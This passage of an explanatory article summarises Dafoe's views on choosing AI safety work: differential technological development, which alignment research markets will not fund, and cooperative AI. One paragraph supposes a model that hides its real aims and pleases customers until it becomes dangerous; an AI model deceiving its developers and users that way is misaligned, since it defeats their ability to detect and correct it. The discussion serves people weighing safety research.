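Founding a company is also the hardest choice to reverse. An adviser who loses confidence in a company can resign immediately, but a founder has to persuade a board and, by then, thousands of employees and many shareholders to change course, and a less careful rival may hire the staff. This is a good reason for someone who is unsure whether the problem is solvable to start with advice or evaluation.

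### Working on what the market will not provide

People who can't stop a technology may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development means speeding up inventions that make the world safer so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which someone could have invented before the car. A vaccine that is ready before an epidemic would also count, as would solar power if it had become cheap enough to replace coal much earlier.

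Dafoe thinks the idea is important and underlies the whole field of AGI safety, but he doubts that it is often practical. Someone first has to find two technical paths that would both work, which is hard enough that anyone who could do it reliably could build a very successful business. They then have to predict which path would turn out better, taking into account all the later inventions each would lead to. People have usually been bad at predicting even the direct effects of a new technology.

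The market may also make the effort redundant. A company can't sell an assistant that ignores instructions, so it will pay for some alignment research anyway. When safety researchers develop a method two years sooner, they make the world safer only if the danger it prevents would have arrived during those two years. Dafoe still thinks alignment research is a very good investment overall, but he advises looking for the part that companies would not otherwise do in time.

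Deception is one problem that a developer might not discover in time through ordinary sales. A model that hides its real aims could please customers until it became dangerous. The problem might also appear suddenly, when it was too late to start a field of research on it.

Researchers can also work on what Dafoe calls cooperative AI, which aims to help AI systems and people reach agreements and avoid conflict. Two hostile governments could still end up at war with the help of AI systems that obeyed them perfectly. Good cooperation might also make up for imperfect alignment, because governments that trusted each other could agree to use AI only where it was safe. Companies will develop some of these skills, since an agent that can't negotiate is a poor product. But a company earns little from preventing a war between two other parties, so Dafoe wants researchers to start this work early.

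He also advises people to think hardest before a large investment, while they can still choose another path. Once a company has built data centres and trained staff around one approach, changing course means writing off much of what it has spent.
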